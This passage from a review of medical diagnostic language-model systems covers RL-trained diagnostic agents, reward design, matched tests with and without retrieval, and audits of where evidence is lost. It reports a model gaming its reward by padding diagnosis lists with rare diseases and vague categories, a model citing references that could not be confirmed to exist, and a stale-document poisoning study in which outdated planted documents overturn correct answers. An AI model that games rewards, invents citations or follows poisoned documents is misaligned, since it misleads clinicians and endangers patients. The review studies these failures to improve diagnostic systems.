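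Three physicians also diagnosed 150 cases. Their average accuracy was 45.6% without help, 60.9% with DeepSeek-R1 and 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch. They appear to have seen the same cases each time, so part of the gain over working alone may come from having seen the cases before. The eight-point difference between the two assistants is more informative because their order was random. The physicians rated Deep-DxSearch higher than DeepSeek-R1 for transparency (4.2 against 3.3 out of 5) but lower for speed (2.0 against 4.0), since they had to read the evidence. In a separate review of Deep-DxSearch's failures, physicians found that it still sometimes diagnosed too early, especially when the disease was rare.

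### TrustMed-RL: adding questions, tests and deferral

Deep-DxSearch can't obtain new findings about a patient, but *TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, October 2026) trained a model with eight billion parameters to run the whole consultation. The model can question a simulated patient, choose from 21 physical examinations and 42 tests, consult eight specialist departments, search 29.65 million passages, and either diagnose or defer. The cases come from published reports of rare diseases.

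The researchers first trained the model to imitate 1,287 consultations by larger models, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They also set limits on the model's actions and raised them during training, from four questions to ten, from ten investigation steps to twenty, and from one search to three.

Its reward for a diagnosis is

R = d × (0.10 + 0.90√c)

where d is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one (or 0.5 if a disease database contradicts the grader), and c is the share of the case's scans and other images for which the model obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. Unlike in Deep-DxSearch, evidence earns nothing if the diagnosis is wrong.

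Zhan and colleagues tested the model on 2,500 cases. In the third column below, a diagnosis counts as correct only if the model also obtained at least half of the available test findings.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with at least half the findings | Consultations with a search | Investigation steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 16.3% | 6.6% | 18.1% | 5.6 |
| After imitation | 24.7% | 18.8% | 53.2% | 10.2 |
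| TrustMed-RL | 37.1% | 32.5% | 93.0% | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9% | 25.7% | 75.6% | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 54.2% | 43.2% | 63.2% | 12.8 |

TrustMed-RL was about as accurate as GPT-4o and based more of its correct diagnoses on adequate evidence. As with Deep-DxSearch, training helped less in unfamiliar settings. On AgentClinic's conversations based on exam questions, training raised accuracy from 53.6% to 62.2%.

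The model may also have learned to investigate too much. It used 17.8 of its 20 investigation steps on average, so many consultations probably still ended because they reached the fixed limit. GPT-5 was far more accurate with fewer steps and searches. The reward includes no penalty for valid but unnecessary tests or searches, although in a hospital tests cost money and some carry risks. Adding a small penalty for each step, weighted by how invasive it is, would be a sensible change.

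The software assigns part of the credit to individual steps by comparing actions the model took at similar stages of different attempts at the same case. This helps distinguish useful tests from pointless ones within a successful attempt. Without this comparison, accuracy was 34.5% instead of 37.1%.

The reward for deferral is harder to justify. Late in training, the model earns 0.45 for deferring, but only on cases that its untrained version and a larger model from the same family had never solved. It loses 0.05 for deferring on any other case, but receives no penalty for a wrong diagnosis after some investigation. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a case belongs to the unsolved group and a 30% chance that the model's best diagnosis is right. Deferring would earn an average of 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.25, while diagnosing with full evidence would earn 0.30. The reward therefore favours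 a diagnosis that is wrong 70% of the time. A developer who wants deferral to protect patients would need to penalise wrong diagnoses more heavily than unnecessary deferrals.

One test suggests that reinforcement learning made the model less careful about checking the images it requested. The researchers sometimes replaced a requested image with one of the wrong part of the body. The model was supposed to notice the error and refer it to a clinician. It caught 73.3% of these errors after imitation training but only 52.6% after reinforcement learning, even though the reward also covered this task.

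### Discouraging long and vague lists

Models can also exploit how a reward defines a correct answer. A model allowed to list several diseases can get a higher reward by listing more of them. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a 7-billion-parameter model during training on pathology cases. The model added rare diseases to every list and used broad categories that a grader would accept for many diseases.

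Their model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists possible diagnoses and requests tests. It then gives a final diagnosis based on the results. If the correct disease is in position i on a list of length L, the reward is

R = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−L/τ))

where τ controls how quickly the reward falls with rank. With τ at 0.8, a correct disease earns 1 if it is the only one on the list, 0.73 if it comes first of three and 0.21 if it comes second of three. The researchers raised τ to 1.5 once the test results were in, which lowers the reward for first of three to 0.56 and so puts more pressure on the model to commit. They also added 0.1 for tests that could distinguish the listed diseases and subtracted 0.3 for vague or impossible diagnoses, such as a disease that the patient's sex rules out.

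Compared with a simple reward for including the right disease, this design shortened the initial lists from 9.6 diseases to 7.4 and raised the accuracy of the final diagnosis from 31.4% to 38.2%. The initial list contained the correct disease in 64.8% of cases, about the same as for QwQ-32B, a much larger model. QwQ-32B still got 48.2% of the final diagnoses right, ten points more, because it was better at using the test results to choose between the candidates.

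## Comparing the system with the same model without retrieval

Better searches, stopping rules and training can make a diagnostic system more accurate, but only a comparison with the same model without retrieval shows whether retrieval itself helps. Retrieval's effect depends heavily on the model, and it has made some strong models less accurate.

### What has to stay the same

Both versions should use the same release of the model, the same prompt apart from the retrieved passages, the same limit on reasoning and the same scoring method. Any other difference could explain a gap between their results.

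Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, show that comparing a retrieval system with different models can exaggerate the benefit of retrieval. They wrote 50 questions based on a German guideline on mouth cancer, and another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A version of GPT-5 that could search the guideline averaged 4.58 for accuracy, while four other models without the guideline averaged 3.66. But GPT-5 without the guideline scored 4.18, so more than half of the gap came from using a better model.

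### Repaired and broken answers

Two accuracy figures show only the net effect of retrieval. Comparing the answers case by case shows how many retrieval repaired (wrong without it, right with it) and how many it broke (right without it, wrong with it):

correct with retrieval = correct without retrieval + repaired − broken

Wind and colleagues tested RaR, a radiology system that researches each answer option separately, on 104 questions. Mistral Large answered 75 correctly without retrieval and 84 with RaR, which corrected 13 of its wrong answers. The paper doesn't report how many correct answers became wrong with RaR, but the number must be 75 + 13 − 84 = 4.

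| Model | Correct without retrieval | Correct with RaR | Repaired | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-0.5B | 38 | 43 | 22 | 17 |
| Ministral-8B | 49 | 69 | 27 | 7 |
| Mistral Large | 75 | 84 | 13 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79 | 84 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79 | 89 | 13 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 83 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 85 | 92 | 7 | 0 |
| o3 | 89 | 91 | 3 | 1 |

RaR gave Qwen 2.5-0.5B and Llama 4 Scout the same net gain of five correct answers, but it made 17 of the small Qwen model's 38 correct answers wrong, compared with 4 of Llama 4 Scout's 79. Across all 25 models, mean accuracy rose from 67% to 75%, but this net gain combines 375 wrong answers that RaR corrected with 179 correct answers that it made wrong.

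Broken answers are worth examining because they can show how retrieved text misleads a model, and because they matter for safety. A system that repairs two diagnoses of a harmless rash and breaks one of a heart attack has higher accuracy, but few clinicians would consider it an improvement.

### Testing whether the difference could be chance

McNemar's test uses only the answers that changed. If retrieval had no effect on accuracy, a changed answer would be as likely to be a repair as a break, like the two sides of a coin. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the real one. With b repaired answers, c broken ones and n = b + c, the exact two-sided P value is

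P = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where m is the smaller of b and c, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. (If b and c are equal, P is 1.) For Mistral Large, n is 17 and m is 4, so P = 2 × 3,214 / 131,072, or 0.049. This is just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same calculation gives 0.016 for GPT-5 and 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1.

But Wind and colleagues tested 25 models, so about one should have a P value below 0.05 by chance even if retrieval does nothing. They therefore adjusted the P values to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The standard method ranks the P values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. GPT-5's P value is the fourth smallest, so its adjusted value is roughly 0.016 × 25 / 4,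 or 0.10. By the formula above, six models had P values below 0.05 before the adjustment. Only Ministral-8B (0.020) and Qwen 2.5-7B (0.041) stayed below 0.05 afterwards. Mistral Large's P value rose to 0.146.

Retrieval may still have helped the other models, because 104 questions are too few to detect a modest gain reliably. If there had been twice as many questions and retrieval had corrected 26 of Mistral Large's answers and made 8 wrong, the same ratio as before, the unadjusted P value would have been 0.003.

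Wind and colleagues also compared average accuracy across all 25 models and found a significant gain (P = 0.0000001). This is weaker evidence than it looks because every model read the same reports on the same questions, so a few unusually helpful reports could have raised all the scores together. Their second test, on 65 new questions, is a better check. The average rose again, but when they divided the models into groups, only the small models' gain was significant.

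### Why stronger models gain less

Compared with the same models without retrieval, RaR changed 152 answers from wrong to right and 69 from right to wrong among the seven smallest models, a net gain of 11 percentage points. Among the six largest, it changed 43 from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong, a net gain of 3 percentage points.

This pattern arises partly because a strong model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. Suppose that retrieval corrects 20% of wrong answers and turns 5% of right answers wrong, whichever model uses it. A model that scores 55% without retrieval gains 9 points from corrections and loses 2.75 from new errors, a net gain of 6.25 points. A model that scores 85% without retrieval gains 3 points and loses 4.25, a net loss of 1.25 points. In practice, bad passages probably mislead strong models less often, but the rate has to be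 very low for those models to benefit from retrieval.

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (November 2025, since revised), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, found a similar pattern in a much larger comparison. They tested nine models on 2,374 exam-style questions and four of them on 1,278 published cases from the JAMA Network's medical journals. For each JAMA case, the model had to give the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. Conventional retrieval searched once and gave the model the top 32 passages. An improved pipeline searched with the model's draft answer and filtered out passages that looked irrelevant. The table shows accuracy without retrieval and the change in percentage points with each kind of retrieval.

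| Model | Exam questions, no retrieval | Conventional | Improved | JAMA cases, no retrieval | Conventional | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | +2.1 | +6.6 | 55.1% | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | +0.7 | +2.6 | 65.5% | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | −0.3 | +3.1 | – | – | – |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | −1.1 | +0.6 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | −1.4 | +1.3 | – | – | – |
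| GPT-4o | 75.7% | +0.2 | +0.5 | 73.2% | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | −0.7 | +1.5 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | −2.0 | −1.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | −2.6 | −1.0 | 85.4% | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Conventional retrieval lowered accuracy on the exam questions for six of the nine models. The improved pipeline did better than conventional retrieval with every model, but the two strongest models scored no higher with it than without retrieval. GPT-5.4's one-point loss on the exam questions with the improved pipeline could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 0.3. Its losses with conventional retrieval are too large to attribute to chance.

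A hospital that upgrades its language model and leaves the retrieval in place could therefore end up with a system that is less accurate than the new model alone, even if it is more accurate than the old system. Kim, Sohn and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison whenever the model, search tool, knowledge base or intended use changes.

The measured effect of retrieval also depends on the test questions. Conventional retrieval raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score across five question sets by 2.1 points, but its score rose by 9.2 points on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and fell by 3.6 on MedQA. Since MedQA's questions mostly describe patients, the average could mislead readers about how well the system would diagnose.

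The same researchers also tested the two Llama models on 2,019 records of hospital dermatology consultations, without giving them answer options. With the improved pipeline, the share of cases in which the model's first diagnosis matched one in the record rose from about 44% to 55% for the 8B model and from 59% to 64% for the 70B model. Because the records came from real patients, this result is more relevant to clinical use than an exam score. The researchers could not test GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 on these records, which had to stay on the hospital's own computers.

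Dermatologists then reviewed the 8B model's diagnoses for 40 of these patients without knowing which version had produced them. They found at least one appropriate diagnosis among the top three in 85% of cases with the improved pipeline and 72.5% without retrieval. However, each version missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in 6 of the 40 cases. Retrieval appears to have improved the lists without reducing these misses, although 40 cases are too few to rule out a modest difference.

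### Whether strong models already know the answers

Kim, Sohn and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what common medical sources contain, so retrieved passages add little, while irrelevant ones can still cause errors. The strong models may also have been trained on the public test questions, which would inflate the scores they get without retrieval. The researchers looked for signs of this, such as a model completing a question word for word from its opening. Removing the suspect questions barely changed the results.

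If the explanation is right, retrieval should still help strong models with information they have not learned, such as a new guideline, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's past records. Exam questions rarely test these, so a poor result on an exam doesn't show that retrieval is useless to a strong model in a clinic.

There is some evidence that retrieval helps with rare cases. *When Cases Get Rare* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 639 questions based on recent, little-cited reports of unusual patients. Each question describes a patient for whom the standard options have run out and asks for the next step, which might be a new test, treatment or diagnosis. GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly without retrieval and up to 82% with retrieved case reports.

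That is a very large gain for a strong model, but the searchable collection included the reports the researchers had used to write the questions. They had changed details such as the patient's age and added unrelated illnesses, so the search still had to match the altered case to the original report. In a clinic, there may be no published report that matches the patient, so the 82% shows only what retrieval can achieve when the right document exists.

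The results on Vollmer and colleagues' guideline questions are more mixed. The table shows the average accuracy of each model's answers, on the same 1-to-5 scale, and the share of answers with fabricated or false content.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with guideline | Fabricated or false content |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 → 4.34 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 → 4.38 | 64% → 4% |
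| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 → 4.34 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 → 4.44 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 → 4.48 | 28% → 4% |

The gains in accuracy for DeepSeek and GPT-5 were not statistically significant. Both models already scored close to the maximum of 5, so they had little room to improve. On another 25 questions from the same guideline, DeepSeek gained 1.24 points and GPT-5 gained 0.64, and both gains were significant. Strong models can therefore benefit from retrieval when a question depends on the exact content of one document.

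The drop in false content was large for every model, which may matter more to a clinician than a small gain in accuracy. But the size of the drop depends on the grader. In an earlier round, surgeons flagged false content in 1.3% of Mistral's answers without the guideline, compared with 36% for the model grader. When both later scored the same set of answers, their overall rates were much closer.

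Vollmer and colleagues also removed all citations to hide from the surgeons which answers had used the guideline, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. An evaluator who expects retrieval to help could easily score the answers that used it more generously. The model grader wasn't told which version it was scoring either, but the same clues may have affected its scores. A developer who wants blind grading should therefore check whether graders can tell the versions apart, and also use measures that need no judgment, such as whether a diagnosis matches a confirmed one.

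These questions came directly from the guideline that the system searched, and only 5 of the original 50 described a patient, so they are a good test of looking up recommendations but a poor test of diagnosis.

Weak models don't always benefit either. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ten sets of medical questions, with four search methods and four knowledge bases. On open-ended questions, retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 82.8% without retrieval and between 77.3% and 80.9% with it, depending on the knowledge base. The paper attributes these results mainly to the models' limited ability to use what they retrieve, though retrieving poor passages could produce the same results.

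Their baselines are surprisingly high. They report 83.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA without retrieval, whereas Xiong and colleagues measured 64.7% and Kim, Sohn and colleagues 67.2%. Differences in prompts or scoring might explain the gap, but it is another reason to trust comparisons within a study more than those between studies.

### Several rounds with stronger models

The studies by Kim, Sohn and colleagues and by Nourbakhsh and colleagues used single-pass retrieval, so their disappointing results may not apply to systems that search repeatedly. A second search can target what the first one missed, which might help a strong model with only narrow gaps in its knowledge. But it also adds text that could mislead the model.

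With GPT-5, RaR corrected seven wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, which is among the most encouraging results for a strong model. However, Wind and colleagues note that GPT-5 at the time sent each request to one of several underlying models, depending on the task. A question with a long report attached may have gone to a more capable model, in which case the comparison wasn't fully matched.

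SEMA-RAG's 12-point gain over DeepSeek-V3.1 without retrieval may come partly from extra processing. Huang, Chen and Cheng let the no-retrieval version reason through each question only once, while SEMA-RAG used several cooperating modules. None of the five models they tested, which included Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, was among the leading models of 2026.

MA-RAG's tests have a similar problem. Wu, Tang and colleagues turned off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, except when it was writing certain search queries. The version without retrieval therefore never used thinking mode. With it on, that version might have scored closer to MA-RAG. Their separate test of repeated revision without retrieval controls for the extra attempts, but not for the effect of thinking mode.

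A newer study, *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), compares searching before the model starts to reason with searching after it has made a first attempt and a second module has criticised the answer. In early trials, raw passages distracted the model, so the developers added a step that condenses them into five to eight points of evidence. The distraction fits the idea that irrelevant text causes much of the harm. The study also includes a check with live web search, but this uses a model from Claude Haiku, Anthropic's line of smaller models.

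Researchers don't seem to have published a matched multi-round test on any of the leading models of late 2026. Gains measured on older or smaller models may not carry over, so anyone building a system on one of these models would have to run the comparison themselves.

### Comparisons that don't measure retrieval

In *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues (2026) tested five models on ten rheumatology cases, with and without guidelines to search. Mixtral, a fairly small model, had the highest diagnostic F1 score, 72%, when it used retrieval. Nemotron-70B without retrieval came second, at 71%.

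This comparison changes both the model and the retrieval. Judging what the guidelines contributed requires Mixtral's score without them, but the main results table gives only the best scores, not matched scores with and without the guidelines. The study has no confidence intervals, and with ten cases, a one-point lead could easily be due to chance. Two rheumatologists judged 9% of the responses unfit for clinical use, in some cases because the model had assumed that the patient had already received a treatment.

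A comparison can also be misleading even when it uses the same model and cases. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested models on descriptions of 121 rare diseases. Qwen2.5-7B got 58 right without retrieval (47.9%) and 96 right with it (79.3%). McNemar's test gave a P value below 0.001, and the published test statistic implies that retrieval corrected 41 wrong answers and made only 3 right answers wrong.

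But the knowledge base consisted of GPT-4o's answers to the same 121 descriptions. GPT-4o had got 109 of them right, so the search usually gave Qwen, the smaller model, a correct diagnosis to copy. When GPT-4o's stored answer was wrong, Qwen's was too. The significance test shows that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but not what caused it.

Zhong and colleagues say they left GPT-4o's mistakes in the knowledge base on purpose, because they mainly wanted to see how accurately the small model would retrieve and repeat what was stored there. The experiment is a reasonable test of that. But it doesn't support their conclusion that retrieval significantly improves the diagnosis of rare diseases, because a new patient's case would not have a ready-made answer in the knowledge base. A fair test would have used independently written descriptions of the diseases, or at least removed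 GPT-4o's answer to each case before testing Qwen on it.

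## Tracing where evidence is lost between search and answer

Retrieval can fail to improve a diagnosis because the search missed the relevant text or because the model received the right passage and didn't use it. These faults need different repairs, but comparing accuracy with and without retrieval doesn't distinguish them, so a developer has to check each stage separately.

### Following the needed facts

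A stage-by-stage audit starts with a list of the facts that a good answer needs. The evaluator then asks four questions:

1. Did the search retrieve passages that support these facts?
2. Did the model cite those passages?
3. Did the facts reach the answer?
4. Are the statements in the answer true?

Three measures describe the search, each using the k highest-ranked passages. A passage counts as relevant if it supports at least one needed fact.

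- Precision at k is the share of the k passages that are relevant.
- The miss rate at k is the share of cases in which none of the k passages is relevant.
- Coverage at k is the share of the needed facts that the k passages support between them.

Suppose a case describes a woman with Addison's disease, and a good answer needs five facts: the disease darkens the skin, it lowers blood sodium, a hormone stimulation test confirms it, patients need replacement steroids, and an untreated crisis can be fatal. The search returns eight passages, of which one describes the skin changes, one covers low sodium, and six are about tiredness in general. Precision is 2/8, or 25%, and coverage is 2/5, or 40%. The case doesn't count as a miss, because the search found something relevant.

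If both relevant passages had been about low sodium, precision would still be 25% but coverage would fall to 20%, so a developer who tracks only precision would miss the drop.

Precision and recall can be measured for citations too. If the model cites the sodium passage and two of the passages on tiredness, one of its three citations is relevant, so citation precision is 33%. It has cited one of the two relevant passages, so citation recall is 50%. The cited passages now support only one of the five needed facts. Citations determine which passages a clinician can check, though they don't prove that the model used those passages.

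### What the experts found

Kim, Sohn and colleagues, who also compared nine models with and without retrieval, used this kind of audit on 200 questions. Half came from patients using an online consultation service, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without the top 16 passages from a single search. Eighteen medical experts, half of them students and half residents or clinical fellows, made 80,482 judgments about the passages, citations and answers.

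| Top 16 passages | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Miss rate | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Coverage | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

Results were worse on all three measures for the exam-style questions, which focus on diagnosis and treatment. The researchers point out that the facts that separate one diagnosis from another may not resemble the question, so a similarity search can miss them. Retrieving more passages raised coverage only slowly and lowered precision. Retrieval also fell short in the radiology system RaR, which found relevant material for only 46% of its questions under a strict check.

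The models then lost some of the evidence the search had found. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, compared with 43.0% for Llama. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama about a quarter. As a result, the passages GPT-4o cited covered 30.6% of the needed facts and those Llama cited covered 22.1%, down from 40.7% for everything retrieved.

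Of the references listed under the answers, 11.1% of GPT-4o's and 34.5% of Llama's did not come from the search. The researchers looked up a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 77.2% of Llama's and 13.3% of GPT-4o's.

The share of GPT-4o's answers that were entirely factual fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it, a difference of 12 answers out of 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. This measure is strict, because a single false statement fails an answer. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. The experts checked about 20 statements per answer, so GPT-4o's drop means roughly one more false statement in every three answers.

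The factuality figures are the least certain part of the audit. When a second expert repeated some of the judgments, agreement was 0.93 for matching citations to passages but only 0.51 for factuality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, for each question, one expert judged all four answers without knowing which had used retrieval, so a strict or lenient expert would have affected the scores with and without retrieval about equally.

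### How retrieval can make an answer worse

The audit suggests two mechanisms. First, irrelevant passages introduce errors. In one answer, GPT-4o stated that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study of how the body processes the drug, which used that dose but did not examine which dose was safe.

In another case, the question was whether poison ivy is contagious. The search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama included some of this material in its answer. The material probably came from the almost 30 million Wikipedia passages in the knowledge base. A reader would spot this mistake immediately. The ibuprofen error is more dangerous because the claim sounds plausible and the citation leads to a real medical study.

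Llama's statements were true 94.0% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85.3% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Difficult questions could explain part of these gaps, since they might lead to both worse searches and more false statements.

The second mechanism is omission: a model given passages may leave out facts it would have included without them. The researchers sorted the needed facts by what happened to the evidence for them, then compared how completely each model's answers covered the same facts with and without retrieval.

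| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The first two rows are hard to interpret. A model usually cites a passage because it is stating a fact from it, so the facts it leaves out tend to fall in the second row whatever the reason for the omission. The third row is better evidence because the search had finished before the model wrote anything. With retrieval, coverage of these facts fell by 7.3 points for Llama but only 1.7 points for GPT-4o. Llama's drop suggests that it narrowed its answer to what the passages discussed. In a diagnostic system, the same narrowing could lead a model to drop Addison's disease from its differential because none of the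 passages mention it.

### Rewriting the query and filtering the passages

Kim, Sohn and colleagues tested an improved pipeline with one fix for each problem. To find more of the needed facts, it searches with the model's draft answer and reasoning, which can include diseases and tests that the case doesn't mention.

The researchers trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' relevance judgments to filter out irrelevant passages. The filter accepts or rejects each of the top 256 passages, and the highest-ranked accepted passages go to the model that writes the answer. If the filter rejects all of them, the model answers without any passages.

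Experts then audited both versions on a sample of the JAMA cases, with Llama-3.1-8B writing the answers. They checked the searches and citations in 27 cases and the answers in 45 cases.

| Measure | Ordinary retrieval | With both repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 8 | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| Miss rate at 8 | 18.5% | 22.2% |
| Coverage at 8 | 33.6% | 41.1% |
| Citation precision | 49.0% | 63.7% |
| Citation recall | 56.7% | 62.1% |
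| True statements | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| Needed facts in the answer | 44.2% | 45.4% |

The repairs improved every measure except the miss rate, which rose from five cases to six. They seem to help searches that already find something useful, but they didn't help the searches that found nothing. The improvements in the answers were small enough to be due to chance.

Neither repair is reliable. More than a third of the passages the model cited were still irrelevant. In cross-validation on the original questions, the filter had an F1 score of only 0.62, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o without special training. A strict filter can also discard the only passage that mentions the right disease, so developers should log rejected passages and check them when the system gets a diagnosis wrong.

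### When the first guess is wrong

Query rewriting depends on the model's first reasoning. In one child's case, the model initially favoured parvovirus B19, a common virus that causes a rash. The search was based on that guess and failed to retrieve evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks. The mistake matters because ehrlichiosis needs antibiotics, which don't work against viruses.

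This system searched only once, so we can only infer what would happen over several rounds. In a loop like i-MedRAG's, the notes from the first round would describe parvovirus, which could lead the model to search for more text about it. The model could correct the error if a passage described a finding the child didn't have or listed ehrlichiosis as a similar-looking disease.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has an independent 30% chance of abandoning a wrong guess in each round. About 34% of wrong guesses would then survive three rounds. If the growing notes halved that chance after each round, to 15% and then 7.5%, about 55% would survive. This example shows why extra rounds may correct fewer errors than a developer expects.

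*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment outside medicine in which models started with a wrong hypothesis and then searched a collection with balanced evidence for the right and wrong answers. The wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 percentage points. The models failed at different stages. Two versions of GPT-5.6 mainly failed to retrieve the contrary evidence, Qwen3-Next tended not to open it, and GLM-5 opened it but still answered incorrectly. The wrong hypothesis had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6.

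In a conversation, a wrong guess can also prevent the system from obtaining the findings that would correct it. In one case in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (2026), a model received a hint to consider abdominal tumours in children. It then asked about tumours and missed the constipation and other bowel symptoms of Hirschsprung disease, a bowel disorder present from birth. In other trials, the model ignored the hint or only partly followed it.

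*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) added misleading evidence to 318 cases that models were diagnosing step by step. Final accuracy fell by up to 26.7 points, and even evidence added late shifted the models towards the wrong disease. A misleading passage from a third search might have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't involve retrieval.

One simple safeguard would be to include a query in every round that contains only the patient's findings and no disease names. MRD-RAG already builds its queries from the patient's own words. To test this safeguard, a developer would need to measure coverage after each round and record when the correct disease first appears in the passages.

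### Outdated passages

A model can accurately cite a relevant passage whose advice is no longer correct. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, 87 of them in medicine. They first asked models about each case without retrieval. When a model answered correctly, they added one outdated document and asked again.

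With neutral wording, the outdated document overturned 37% of the correct medical answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 30% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document over conflicting prior knowledge, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. Larger models were no safer. Llama-3.1-70B changed 58 of 64 correct answers with the instruction, and GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 in a separate stress test.

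When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated document with an up-to-date one, none of the six open models they tested changed a correct medical answer to a wrong one. The models were following whichever document they received. Instructions to rely on retrieved text are meant to stop a model from inventing facts, but they evidently also make it more likely to repeat outdated ones.

Showing the model the document's date did little to solve the problem. Another test used the same document throughout and changed only the date on which the model was answering, so that the advice was either still valid or already out of date. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, it switched in all 50. Llama-3.1-70B improved from 7 to at least 47, while smaller models improved much less.

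A knowledge base should therefore record when a recommendation stopped applying, as well as when it was published. Someone has to supply that information, and a mistake could make the system reject advice that is still valid. The researchers also tried ranking newer documents higher. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could make the ranking favour outdated documents.

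These experiments used very short documents that each stated a single recommendation. A full guideline might contain clues that it is old, or it might be more persuasive. The examples also include many treatment recommendations, so the rates may differ for diagnosis.

### Passages that disagree

Searches often return passages that contradict each other, and their order can affect the answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six small open models on 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it.

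| Documents in the prompt | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct one only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect one only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct one first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect one first | 71.4% |

When given only the incorrect page, the models did worse than random guessing. When given both the correct and incorrect pages, they did no better than without retrieval, even when the correct page came first. Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. A developer can run the same check by shuffling the retrieved passages and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

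Deferring whenever the model is unsure may not protect patients if the retrieved evidence is wrong. When the only document was incorrect, keeping just the most confident answers slightly lowered accuracy. Han and colleagues trained a detector of confident mistakes that worked much better, but they trained it separately for each arrangement of documents, and a real system wouldn't know in advance that its only document was wrong. A version designed to work across arrangements was no better than confidence alone when the only document was incorrect.

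Disagreement between sources may also explain why searching for current guidelines sometimes fails. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-5 two sets of search tools, its accuracy on current recommendations rose by 5.6 points with one and fell by 3.2 with the other. In one failure, the system retrieved the correct guideline, but a web search added other documents. The researchers attribute the failure to conflict between the guideline and those documents, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

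Journal articles can disagree for good reasons, such as differences between the patients studied. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts. The models wrongly attributed 34.9% of genuine conflicts to differences in study conditions. A clinician reading such an explanation might not realise that the evidence was unsettled.

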